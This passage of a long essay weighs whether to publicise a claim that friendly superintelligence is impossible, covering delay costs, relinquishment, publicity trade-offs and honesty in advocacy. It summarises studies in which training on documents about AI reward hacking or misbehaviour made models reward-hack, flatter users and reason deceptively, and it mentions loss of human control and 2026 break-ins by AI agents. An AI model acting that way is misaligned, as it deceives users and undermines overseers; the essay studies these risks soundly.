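4. The first one would not have time to stop them.
5. Somebody will therefore build a superintelligence without a proof that it is friendly, whatever safety researchers do.

A reader raised the usual objection that an AI could be safe enough without a proof. The blogger agreed that engineers build reliable bridges by allowing a margin of safety, but thought this would be harder with a machine that might change its own goals. The blogger later added a note to the post saying they had become more optimistic, but did not explain why.

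The post also concedes that even a tiny chance that the argument is wrong would make safety research worthwhile. The arithmetic supports this, since a safety researcher who reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives. Only someone almost certain that friendly AI is impossible in principle should find the work pointless, and even then it might help with weaker systems.

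But people don't choose careers by arithmetic alone, and it is hard to spend years on a problem you don't expect to solve. Yudkowsky tried to address this in April 2022 in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, where he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that people should aim to help it die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling those odds earns one point, however low they start.

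This lets researchers feel that they are succeeding even when they expect to lose, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of survival to about 2%, and a 50% chance to about 67%. Both earn one point, but the second adds 17 times as much to the chance of survival.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, objected to the slogan a few days later in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win you the game. A losing player should identify their outs and play as though one will come. Ladish worried that people who focused on dying well would stop looking for ways to win. Yudkowsky's scoring system also rewards looking for ways to win, so the two men disagreed more about which words would keep researchers looking than about what researchers should do.

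Readers raised similar concerns in response to *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, written before ChatGPT by someone who no longer endorses it. It was about what people should do if Yudkowsky was right that nobody would solve alignment in time. One reader shared Yudkowsky's pessimism but worried that others were overshooting from "very dire" to "totally hopeless", because people tend to assume a problem is either easy or impossible. Another thought declaring a problem hard stops people from noticing simple solutions.

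The post treated the bad news as a reason to spend more on alignment research. It guessed that the world was spending $100 million a year on this research and that progress grew with the square root of spending. Twenty times as much money would then make research $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as fast, so five years would achieve what would otherwise take 22. The example shows why a prediction that alignment won't be solved in time needn't discourage anyone.

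A claim of impossibility in principle would require a bigger change. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that nobody can ever reliably predict what a highly intelligent AI will do. If a simple method could predict its decisions, the AI could use it on itself and know its decision before thinking it through, which they believe no reasoning mind can do. They say that if they are right, safety researchers will have to rethink their whole approach and its relation to politics. Some might then stop trying to design a safe superintelligence and start helping governments prevent an unsafe one.

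MIRI, which had worked on friendly AI for longer than any other organisation, acted on its own pessimistic message by moving most of its effort away from technical research. In January 2024 it announced that informing policymakers and the public would take priority over that research, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time without a government effort to stop the most advanced AI development.

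The AI safety field as a whole has kept growing. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 people were working full-time on technical safety research in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and that the number in policy and other non-technical safety work had grown from 100 to 500. Yudkowsky spent those three years saying publicly that the technical problem was close to hopeless, so his pessimism clearly didn't empty the field. It may have slowed the growth or steered some people towards policy, but its effect is hard to isolate because ChatGPT came out in the same period and brought in money and recruits that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

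### Could pessimistic writing make AI behave worse?

AI models learn from what people write, including what people write about AI. Training them on thousands of predictions that AI will deceive and overpower humanity might teach them to behave that way.

Two experiments suggest this can happen. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude tends to cheat to earn rewards. The documents included no examples of cheating to copy, but the models became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst behaviour but left some subtler effects.

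In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about AI behaving badly made the models noticeably more likely to choose harmful actions in tests. Adding documents about AI behaving well reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

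Both teams used large quantities of artificial text, mostly about how AI systems behave. A mathematical argument that nobody can verify a superintelligence might have little effect of this kind, though a vivid story about an AI that outwits its makers might have more. Such stories have been common in science fiction for decades, so a few more warnings would probably add little. Developers who are still concerned can filter the warnings out of their training data or add more examples of AI behaving well, without keeping the warnings from the public.

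## Would less AI research be a good outcome?

If friendly superintelligence is impossible in principle, less research towards superintelligence would be good, though a temporary slowdown would only postpone the disaster. If friendly superintelligence is possible, a slowdown helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, and giving up superintelligence forever could mean losing the most useful invention in history. The answer also depends on whose interests count, because people alive today would lose far more from a delay than people who haven't been born yet.

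### If friendly AI is impossible

If any superintelligence would kill everyone, postponing it by ten years would give billions of people up to ten more years of life. Someone aged 85 might live out a full life, but a baby born today would die at ten. Only relinquishing superintelligence would let that child grow up and have descendants.

If friendly AI is impossible, people would also lose nothing by giving up superintelligence, because all the cures and riches they hope for from it depend on its being friendly. They would lose something only if they also gave up weaker AI that they could have used safely.

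However, a proof that friendly AI is impossible might not mean that everyone would die. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill all humans. People who expect to survive a misaligned superintelligence have less reason to want a halt, though living under a machine indifferent to their welfare would still be unappealing.

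### Does a delay make AI safer?

If friendly AI is possible, the case for less research is that safety needs time to catch up. Wei Dai gave this reason for opposing progress that brings superintelligence closer without helping to make it safe. In *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, Dai added that anyone dismissing the problem would have to argue that superintelligence is impossible, that the future will turn out close to the best possible even if everyone just pursues their own research, or that people don't really care about the far future. Grace thinks slowing down a dangerous technology is usually sensible, whereas racing to build it depends on a very specific theory and would be terrible if that theory were wrong.

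Whether less AI research would be good depends on which research slows down. Suppose that capability research will produce a superintelligence in 10 years, and that safety research needs 15 years to make one friendly. If both go at half speed, superintelligence arrives after 20 years and the safety methods after 30, which is still too late. If only capability research goes at half speed, the safety methods arrive five years early. Bostrom argues that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. Grace's proposal to move money out of dangerous projects would do this if the money went to research that helps people understand AI.

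How much a delay improves safety depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. In one alternative, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original path, with no milestone more than a year late. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than Gan's main estimate. Customers would get nothing for two years, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services.

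This works because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are best treated as illustrative. In Gan's model, a delay can also be useless or harmful. If a laboratory develops AI more slowly without doing more safety research, each new AI system is as dangerous to create as before, and people spend longer exposed to the existing ones.

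Another difficulty is that some safety research may have to wait for the AI it is meant to make safe. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post doubted that anyone could have designed provably secure online banking before the internet existed. Bostrom similarly argues that once developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, researchers can test that system and use it to speed up their own work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year. He therefore advises developers to move quickly towards AGI and pause just before they fully deploy it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

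Bostrom's plan requires developers to know when to pause, but they may not know how close they are to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping earlier because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop dangerous abilities. Under Bostrom's plan, developers would also have to pause when deploying would be most profitable and their rivals are probably close behind.

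### What would a delay cost people alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Bostrom argues that a friendly superintelligence could cure these diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, a one-year delay could result in 62 million deaths.

AI is already contributing to medicine on a much smaller scale. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to help discover rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease that usually kills within a few years. In a trial of 71 patients published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those given a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial might find a smaller benefit. But a halt to all AI research would also stop work like this.

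Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With a friendly superintelligence, they would have the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is $x$, building it increases life expectancy when

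$$1400(1-x) > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today and $r$ the rate at which it falls. Let $m_0$ be the present annual death rate, 1/40, and $m_1$ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

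$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. Some results are:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years | 1.9 years |

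Fast safety research makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow research usually makes waiting pointless because people die faster than the risk falls. But if the risk is extremely high and never falls, as the strongest impossibility claim implies, the best choice is never to launch.

The advice to launch now at a 50% risk of killing everyone would appal many people. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Allowing for this caution makes the best delay longer, but not dramatically. He also points out that the ideal launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not be able to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would tend to mean an earlier launch.

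Surgeons also ask for the patient's consent. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Developers don't seem to have that agreement in the United States, where 64% of people in a poll cited by Roussel and colleagues said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

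### Do future generations count?

Bostrom's 2026 calculations count only people who already exist. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live, which makes a delay seem far less harmful. If humanity could survive for a billion years, a ten-year delay would be a hundred-millionth of that time. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. Someone who counts future people equally should therefore accept a very long delay if it makes extinction slightly less likely.

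They shouldn't wait indefinitely, however, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this danger against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a few per cent of AI risk can be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose that other catastrophes have an annual chance $h$ of ending humanity until a friendly superintelligence removes the danger. Humanity's chance of survival is then greatest if the launch happens when the AI risk has fallen to

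$$p=\frac{h}{h+r}$$

Suppose an AI launched today would be 50% likely to kill everyone, this risk falls by 10% a year, and $h$ is 0.1%. The best time to launch is then in 38 years, when the AI risk is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's formula for people now alive, it is in nine years, when the risk is still 19%. So two people who agree about all the technical facts could still disagree by almost thirty years about when to launch.

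Neither view seems complete. Haggstrom objects that existing people care about more than how long they live, and that he cares about future generations. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar objection. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but thought it could be one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each have a say. He had planned to analyse the interests of future people as well, but wrote in a note on the paper's online version that this "might never get done". His figures therefore estimate only what existing people would lose from a delay, and fall well short of showing that a delay would be wrong.

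If friendly AI is possible, permanent relinquishment is harder to justify on either view than delay. People now alive and every later generation would lose their chance of a much longer life. Bostrom worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, because the people with power over the decision may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. By the time they are old, younger people with the same preference will have replaced them.

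Grace finds the idea that AI research would never restart so wild that she suspects she is missing part of the argument. She may be too confident, since a strict global ban could last a very long time. Still, people can repeal a mistaken ban but can't undo human extinction, which is a good reason to prefer too much delay to too little when it's unclear whether friendly AI is possible.

### Could AI prevent other catastrophes?

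A friendly superintelligence might also protect humanity from engineered diseases or nuclear war. The formula above accounts for this. If other catastrophes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year instead of 0.1%, the best delay would fall from 38 years to 17, and the launch would come when the AI risk was about 9%.

But AI could make some of those catastrophes more likely before it helps to prevent them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that advanced AI might promote peace by reducing scarcity, monitoring arms control agreements and helping leaders avoid misunderstandings. But AI might also tempt governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for launching a retaliatory strike. A country might attack first if it feared that a rival's superintelligence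 would soon be able to find its submarines and destroy its nuclear deterrent. A race to build AI would make these dangers worse.

Superintelligence might not be able to rescue us from harm done with earlier AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a group that uses AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence couldn't easily put this right, because the same group would control it. Faster progress brings both superintelligence and such a coup closer. If friendly AI is impossible, superintelligence will never rescue us, so people will have to deal with pandemics and wars in other ways.

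### Who would stop first?

A warning is most likely to persuade careful people. If they leave the field, careless developers may build superintelligence instead. Scott Alexander, whose objections Grace discusses, worried that campaigns to slow AI would mostly affect the United States and its most safety-minded companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warns that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

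Whether the delay is worth the added risk depends on how long it lasts and how much safer the remaining developers become. Suppose a careful laboratory and a reckless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful laboratory's AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the reckless one's a 50% chance, so the overall risk is 35%. If the careful laboratory leaves, the risk rises to 50%.

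Now suppose that the careful laboratory's departure also delays superintelligence, and that safety research reduces the reckless laboratory's risk by 10% a year. The delay has to last about 3.4 years to bring the risk back down to 35%. If safety research halves the risk each year, about six months is enough. If the reckless laboratory ignores safety research, or if the careful researchers were the ones doing it, no delay will make up for their departure.

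If friendly AI is impossible, a careful laboratory protects nobody by staying in the race to build AI, so any delay it causes by leaving is a benefit.

Grace thinks Americans who worry about losing to China forget that other countries can act too. If this fear is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

A careful laboratory can also pause without dropping out. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work and resumes before a rival overtakes it. Such a pause can't be longer than the lead, which Bostrom puts at no more than a few months.

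### Would progress return as a sudden jump?

During a pause, chip makers might keep producing faster processors and researchers might keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could combine these advances and make several years' progress very quickly. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. If available computing power doubled every six months, a developer would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. Bostrom fears that this could be riskier than steady progress, because society would have had no chance to get used to the AI systems in between. After a long enough pause, people might even be able to run a superintelligence on a home computer, and no government could then enforce a ban.

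The size of the jump would depend on what happened during the pause. AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a long halt would probably reduce investment in new ones. Grace thinks the arguments that going fast now is safer are plausible but could go either way, and she knows of no decisive analysis.

A laboratory with more computing power also doesn't have to use it all at once. In Gan's model, the same growth that creates an overhang lets a laboratory develop AI at the old pace while spending much more on safety. But a laboratory would do this only if somebody required it to or if it wasn't worried about its rivals. Pausing and then returning to an unrestricted race could well be worse than never pausing, so a pause needs rules for how development will restart. Under permanent relinquishment, nobody restarts and the main problem is enforcement, which gets harder as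 computers improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes limits on research into better algorithms too, while expressing dislike of restricting research.

### Could people stop only superintelligence?

Ideally, a warning would stop work on superintelligence but not on narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Grace thinks narrow systems could do a lot for medicine and longevity, especially if some of the effort now going into general AI went into them instead. The drug rentosertib is a small example, since its discovery didn't require superintelligence.

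Success with narrow AI would make it easier to wait for more powerful AI. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at today's death rates. He doubts that early AI systems will reduce deaths that quickly, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials. Some narrow systems are also dangerous themselves, such as one that helps terrorists design a virus.

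Limiting the halt to superintelligence would be difficult. The proposed international agreement is meant to have almost no effect on research outside AI, but according to the proposal, its restrictions within AI might have to be fairly broad. General-purpose language models would be the hardest case, because they help doctors and programmers today and are also the most likely route to superintelligence.

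A halt could also stop useful research while dangerous research continues. Bostrom warns that governments might exempt work on national security, which would move AI research into secret military programmes with more interest in destructive uses. Badly written rules could slow down useful products without reducing the main danger. A vague warning that "AI is deadly" could scare students away from medical AI while the largest companies carried on. For people who want to keep the benefits of AI, it is therefore important that the warning is specifically about superintelligence.

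### If disaster is certain, is it better to have it early?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that if AI is certain to fail disastrously, safety measures make things worse. They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their "climb to Armageddon" argument applies the same reasoning to AI:

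1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures prevent early failures, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and his colleagues don't expect readers to accept this easily, and they present it as a puzzle about which premise to reject.

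An optimist would reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible programmers and regulators, and because perfect safety requires precision, while a powerful machine can do enormous damage at random. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a brief period when danger was ahead could cause a catastrophe. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect forever, but they fall well short of showing that failure is certain.

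Others would try to limit the damage from AI, as a net does when a climber falls. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures also let developers carry on for longer, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. They accept that some measures would both help the climber and soften her fall, such as handles on the rock that she can grab on the way down. For AI, this could mean designing systems that people can reliably interrupt.

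Cappelen and colleagues mention only in a footnote that the second premise has a limit. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes little difference. They think AI may have no such limit, because a superintelligence could do worse than kill us. But if extinction is the worst that can happen and the next failure would already cause it, then safety measures that postpone the failure by 20 years give billions of people 20 more years of life.

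The argument also assumes that people will keep building more powerful AI. If they stopped, they could make existing systems safer without making a later disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues suggest looking further into the possibility that humanity will choose not to build superintelligence. Someone who accepts their first premise has at least as good a reason to call for a halt to building more powerful AI as to oppose safety work.

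Refusing the chalk makes sense only if a small fall would persuade her to give up climbing. Suppose that without safety research, a failure soon kills 10,000 people. Let $s$ be the chance that this makes humanity abandon superintelligence forever. If it doesn't, a later failure kills all eight billion. With safety research there is no early failure, and the research has a chance $q$ of preventing the later one. Safety research is then expected to save more lives if

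$$(1-q)\times 8\text{ billion} < 10{,}000 + (1-s)\times 8\text{ billion}$$

which is true whenever $q$ is at least as large as $s$. If friendly AI is impossible and nobody will stop voluntarily, $q$ is zero, and even a small chance of learning from an early disaster favours letting it happen. If safety research has a reasonable chance of working, the conclusion is reversed unless an early disaster is even more likely to end the climb.

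The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were much milder failures, and OpenAI and Anthropic resumed most of their work within weeks or months. A failure that killed 10,000 people might lead to a permanent halt, but governments might instead demand stricter safety measures, in which case AI development would continue.

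## How should someone decide whether to publicise the claim?

Suppose someone has what looks like a good argument that friendly superintelligence is impossible. If they publish it, developers might give up on superintelligence, or funders might give up on safety research that would have worked. A short calculation can weigh these effects, but the result depends mostly on two numbers that nobody knows.

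### A simple model of publicity

Let $q$ be the chance that the claim is true, and $s$ the chance that publicity then leads to lasting relinquishment. Let $V$ be the value of a future with friendly AI and $V'$ the value of a future without superintelligence. If the claim is true and people build superintelligence anyway, the future is worth nothing.

Publicity can also do harm if the claim is false. It might drive away safety researchers, persuade only the careful developers to leave, or attract new developers by making AI sound powerful. On the other hand, it might slow capability research and give safety research time to catch up. Let $r$ be the net fall in the chance of a good future once all of this is added up. Publicity is worthwhile if

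$$q\,s\,V' > (1-q)\,r\,V$$

For example, if $q=0.3$, $s=0.02$, $V'=0.5V$ and $r=0.01$, the expected gain from publicity is $0.3\times0.02\times0.5V = 0.003V$ and the expected loss is $0.7\times0.01V = 0.007V$, so keeping quiet is better. With the other values unchanged, publishing is better if $r$ is below about 0.0043. If slowing down helps on balance, $r$ is negative and publicity does good whether or not the claim is true.

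With $q$ and $V'$ unchanged, the net benefit in thousandths of $V$ is:

| Chance of lasting relinquishment ($s$) | Slowing down helps ($r=-1\%$) | Slight harm ($r=0.1\%$) | Larger harm ($r=1\%$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +8.5 | +0.8 | −5.5 |
| 2% | +10 | +2.3 | −4 |
| 10% | +22 | +14.3 | +8 |

None of these values for $s$ and $r$ is absurd, and they support opposite decisions. People can argue about $q$ by checking the proof, but they have no similar way to check $s$, because nobody has published a convincing proof of this kind and watched what happened. Even the size of the audience is hard to predict, since Jacob Coxon's warning spread far more widely than the similar warnings Lichtenberg compared it with.

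The two unknowns are also connected, because an argument persuasive enough to stop AI development if it's true could stop it even if it's false. Suppose the chance of that is also 2%, and that people otherwise had an 80% chance of building a friendly superintelligence. Relinquishment would then replace a future worth $0.8V$ on average with one worth $0.5V$. A 2% chance of this is an expected loss of $0.006V$, which is enough by itself to make publicity a mistake. But if people had only a 40% chance of success, relinquishment would be an improvement even though friendly AI was possible. So someone who expects developers to fail could want people to act on the impossibility claim without being sure it's true.

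The model leaves out the years of life that people would gain if superintelligence were merely delayed, which matter most to someone who counts only people alive today. In Bostrom's illustrative figures, people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with a friendly one. With those figures as $V'$ and $V$, the 2% chance of relinquishment is worth 0.24 years per person. If publicity delays superintelligence by just one year when the claim is true, that adds another 0.3 years. But the expected loss if the claim is false is 9.8 years, so on this view publicity looks like a bad bet unless $r$ is tiny or negative.

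### Choosing a message for the reaction it will provoke

When the direct effects are so uncertain, people may look for clever indirect ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes what he calls second-guessing arguments. People who make these arguments assume that others won't respond sensibly to an honest case, and conclude that it's better to play on their biases. For example, someone might welcome a small disaster because it would scare people into preparing for a big one.

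Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, quotes an example that Bostrom took from Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. It applies to any dangerous technology and goes roughly like this:

1. The risks are great, and reducing them will take a long period of serious preparation.
2. People will start preparing only when they take the technology seriously.
3. They will take it seriously only when a large effort to build it is under way.
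4. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, because the supporting technologies are less advanced.
5. Starting now therefore gives people the most time to prepare.

The danger of the technology, which looked like a reason to stop, has become a reason to begin immediately.

Bostrom doesn't endorse such arguments, partly because it is hard to predict what will happen to a message once other people have ignored it, misunderstood it or used it for their own purposes. He accepts that someone might still predict the near-term effects well enough to act on them, but he also has a moral objection. If everyone tries to outwit everyone else, it becomes harder to find out what people really think, and harder for honest people to win trust.

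People may choose what to say about friendly AI for its effect on developers, rather than because they believe it. Someone who thinks friendly AI is very difficult but possible might call it impossible to frighten developers. A person who does believe it is impossible might keep quiet so that companies keep hiring safety researchers, who could at least slow development from the inside.

The reaction to recent warnings suggests that such plans could easily go wrong. Coxon attacked the AI companies, but Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies deflect criticism by flooding the debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette makers decided in 1953 to answer awkward evidence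 by calling for more research. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, followed the same September warnings but remained more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. An exaggerated claim of impossibility would give all three writers another reason to dismiss such warnings.

Haggstrom had a personal reason to be wary of Drexler's argument, because it would have given him a convenient excuse for having worked on two projects ultimately aimed at building AGI. He preferred a simpler defence, that by taking part he could get more AI researchers to care about controlling AGI, though he admitted that he might be deluding himself. Second-guessing arguments can justify almost anything, including what a person already wanted to do, so there is good reason to distrust them even when their predictions seem plausible.

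### Should people just say what they believe?

Haggstrom often says what he thinks even when he knows it isn't the best strategy. His nightmare is a debate in which everyone says only what is useful, so that nobody can tell what anyone believes.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, defend a stricter view in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people who privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly supported milder policies, because they thought a halt was unrealistic and didn't want to seem extreme. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They argue that you should be honest even if you think honesty makes doom more likely.

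Most of their reasons, however, are about effects. They say that so many people who agreed with them kept quiet that others often told them they were a minority. They also argue that junior staff copy their leaders' evasions, and that people can't coordinate to stop AI if they hide that they want to. They present honesty as a duty, but they also think that people who keep quiet have misjudged the effects. A person deciding whether to speak can easily imagine losing influence, but may not notice that their silence makes the next person who speaks up look like a crank.

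This is a strong argument for speaking, but "lying" is too broad a word for keeping quiet. One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't hide their preference. In the replies to *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* on another forum, a reader who had interviewed people working on AI policy thought it was a lie to play down your worst fears when someone asks about them, but not to leave them unmentioned. A contributor to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who hide their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but after moving to Washington had become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

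Some evidence suggests that blunt warnings are better received than cautious people expect. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, reports that of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached for comments on their book, five praised it strongly and another gave it qualified support. He also describes a dinner at which his companions dared to tell an elected official only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much bigger worry.

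These are anecdotes from an author promoting a book. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment on the book, and no member of Congress who praised it privately had agreed to do so in public. But the dinner shows how second-guessing a listener can fail, since the guests softened their message for someone who already believed the stronger version.

Some people inside the companies also seem able to speak out. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urges AI company employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so openly. A year later, three safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's account, and one of them called it "broadly accurate". The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed the following month might see more risk in speaking out, though the company denies firing them for it.

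It would be dishonest to call friendly AI impossible in principle if you believe only that nobody will build it in time, or to deny your view when someone asks. But honesty doesn't require you to publish a proof as soon as you finish it, and you could spend six months looking for mistakes first.

### What if the claim turns out to be wrong?

The economist Robin Hanson worries that the public will learn to ignore warnings about AI risk if too many come too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he compares AI risk to space colonisation. Enthusiasts have been announcing for 50 years that the time for it has come, so perhaps nobody will believe them when it does.

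Hanson distinguishes between warning that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and warning that it will break soon. An expert who says "could" keeps their credibility if the pipe holds. He thinks this is much easier in a field with 100 experts than in one that also has 100,000 fans, because experts can't control what fans say. In computer security, his example of a field with few fans, experts give careful warnings that are roughly right, but most companies ignore them because of more immediate business concerns. Caution may therefore preserve a speaker's credibility without prompting action.

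Hanson also thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks far too long, but the worry doesn't depend on his forecast. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives, and argues that people who exaggerated the abilities of today's AI have mainly made the companies more powerful.

Some versions of the impossibility claim are more likely than others to look like false alarms. "Superintelligence will kill everyone this decade" will be proved wrong if the decade ends without a disaster, but "Friendly superintelligence is impossible in principle" includes no date, so years without a disaster can't refute it. Listeners who remember either claim as "AI will kill us" may still count every harmless new chatbot as a false alarm. A warning can also look false because people heeded it. If everyone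 gave up superintelligence, there would be no disaster to confirm the warning, and people might dismiss it, just as many decided that the Y2K computer bug had never been a serious problem after programmers spent years fixing it.

A refuted proof would be more embarrassing than a missed forecast, because critics could point to the exact mistake. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the people giving warnings are careful and a 20% chance that they are alarmists. Careful people warn in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, while alarmists always warn. If the listener initially thinks a danger is 20% likely to be real, a warning raises this to 45%.

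Now suppose the listener has already seen one of these people's warnings turn out to be false. Alarmists give false warnings far more often than careful people do, so the chance that these people are careful falls from 80% to 29%. Their next warning raises the listener's estimate of a danger from 20% to only 25%. The false warning has removed most of the next one's effect, even though the next one might be backed by a sound proof.

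Even if friendly AI is impossible, publishing a faulty proof of this could be worse than publishing nothing, because anyone who later found a sound proof would have to persuade people who remembered the faulty one. So anyone thinking of publishing should ask how likely their argument is to survive criticism, as well as how likely the claim is to be true.

In practice, the damage might be small. CSER published its objections to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* within a month, and Yudkowsky and Soares still found a large audience four years later, though most of that audience had probably never heard of the paper. It would be much harder to recover from publicising a proof that made headlines around the world and was then refuted.

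### Ways to publish

Publishing the whole argument at once is the fastest option and lets anyone check it. It makes sense if superintelligence may be only months away, or if others are about to publish something similar. But it takes only one overconfident person to publish, so the unilateralist's curse applies too. Anyone who knows that others have found the same argument and kept quiet should ask them why.

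Expert review delays publication but makes a public failure less likely. Suppose that 40 out of 100 arguments for the impossibility of friendly AI contain a fatal mistake, and that reviewers catch 30 of those. Seventy arguments then reach the public and ten of them are wrong, so the failure rate falls from 40% to about 14%. The best reviewers would be people who want the argument to fail, such as AI developers who hope to build a friendly superintelligence. Similarly, the biologists who warned about mirror life spent about a year trying to refute the danger themselves.

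If a warning about AI rests on economic arguments, Hanson thinks economists should have a chance to criticise them. He complains that people worried about AI tend to answer offhand remarks by famous critics and neglect the critics who have thought about it longest. He also suggests asking people who agree with a conclusion whether they agree for the same reasons. Two people might both say that friendly AI is impossible, one because of the halting problem and the other because time is short, and so have no shared argument to defend.

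Review also carries risks. Reviewers could leak a garbled version of the argument, and a company that sees it early could prepare a public response before anyone else has read the argument. Authors can reduce the second risk by setting a publication date in advance.

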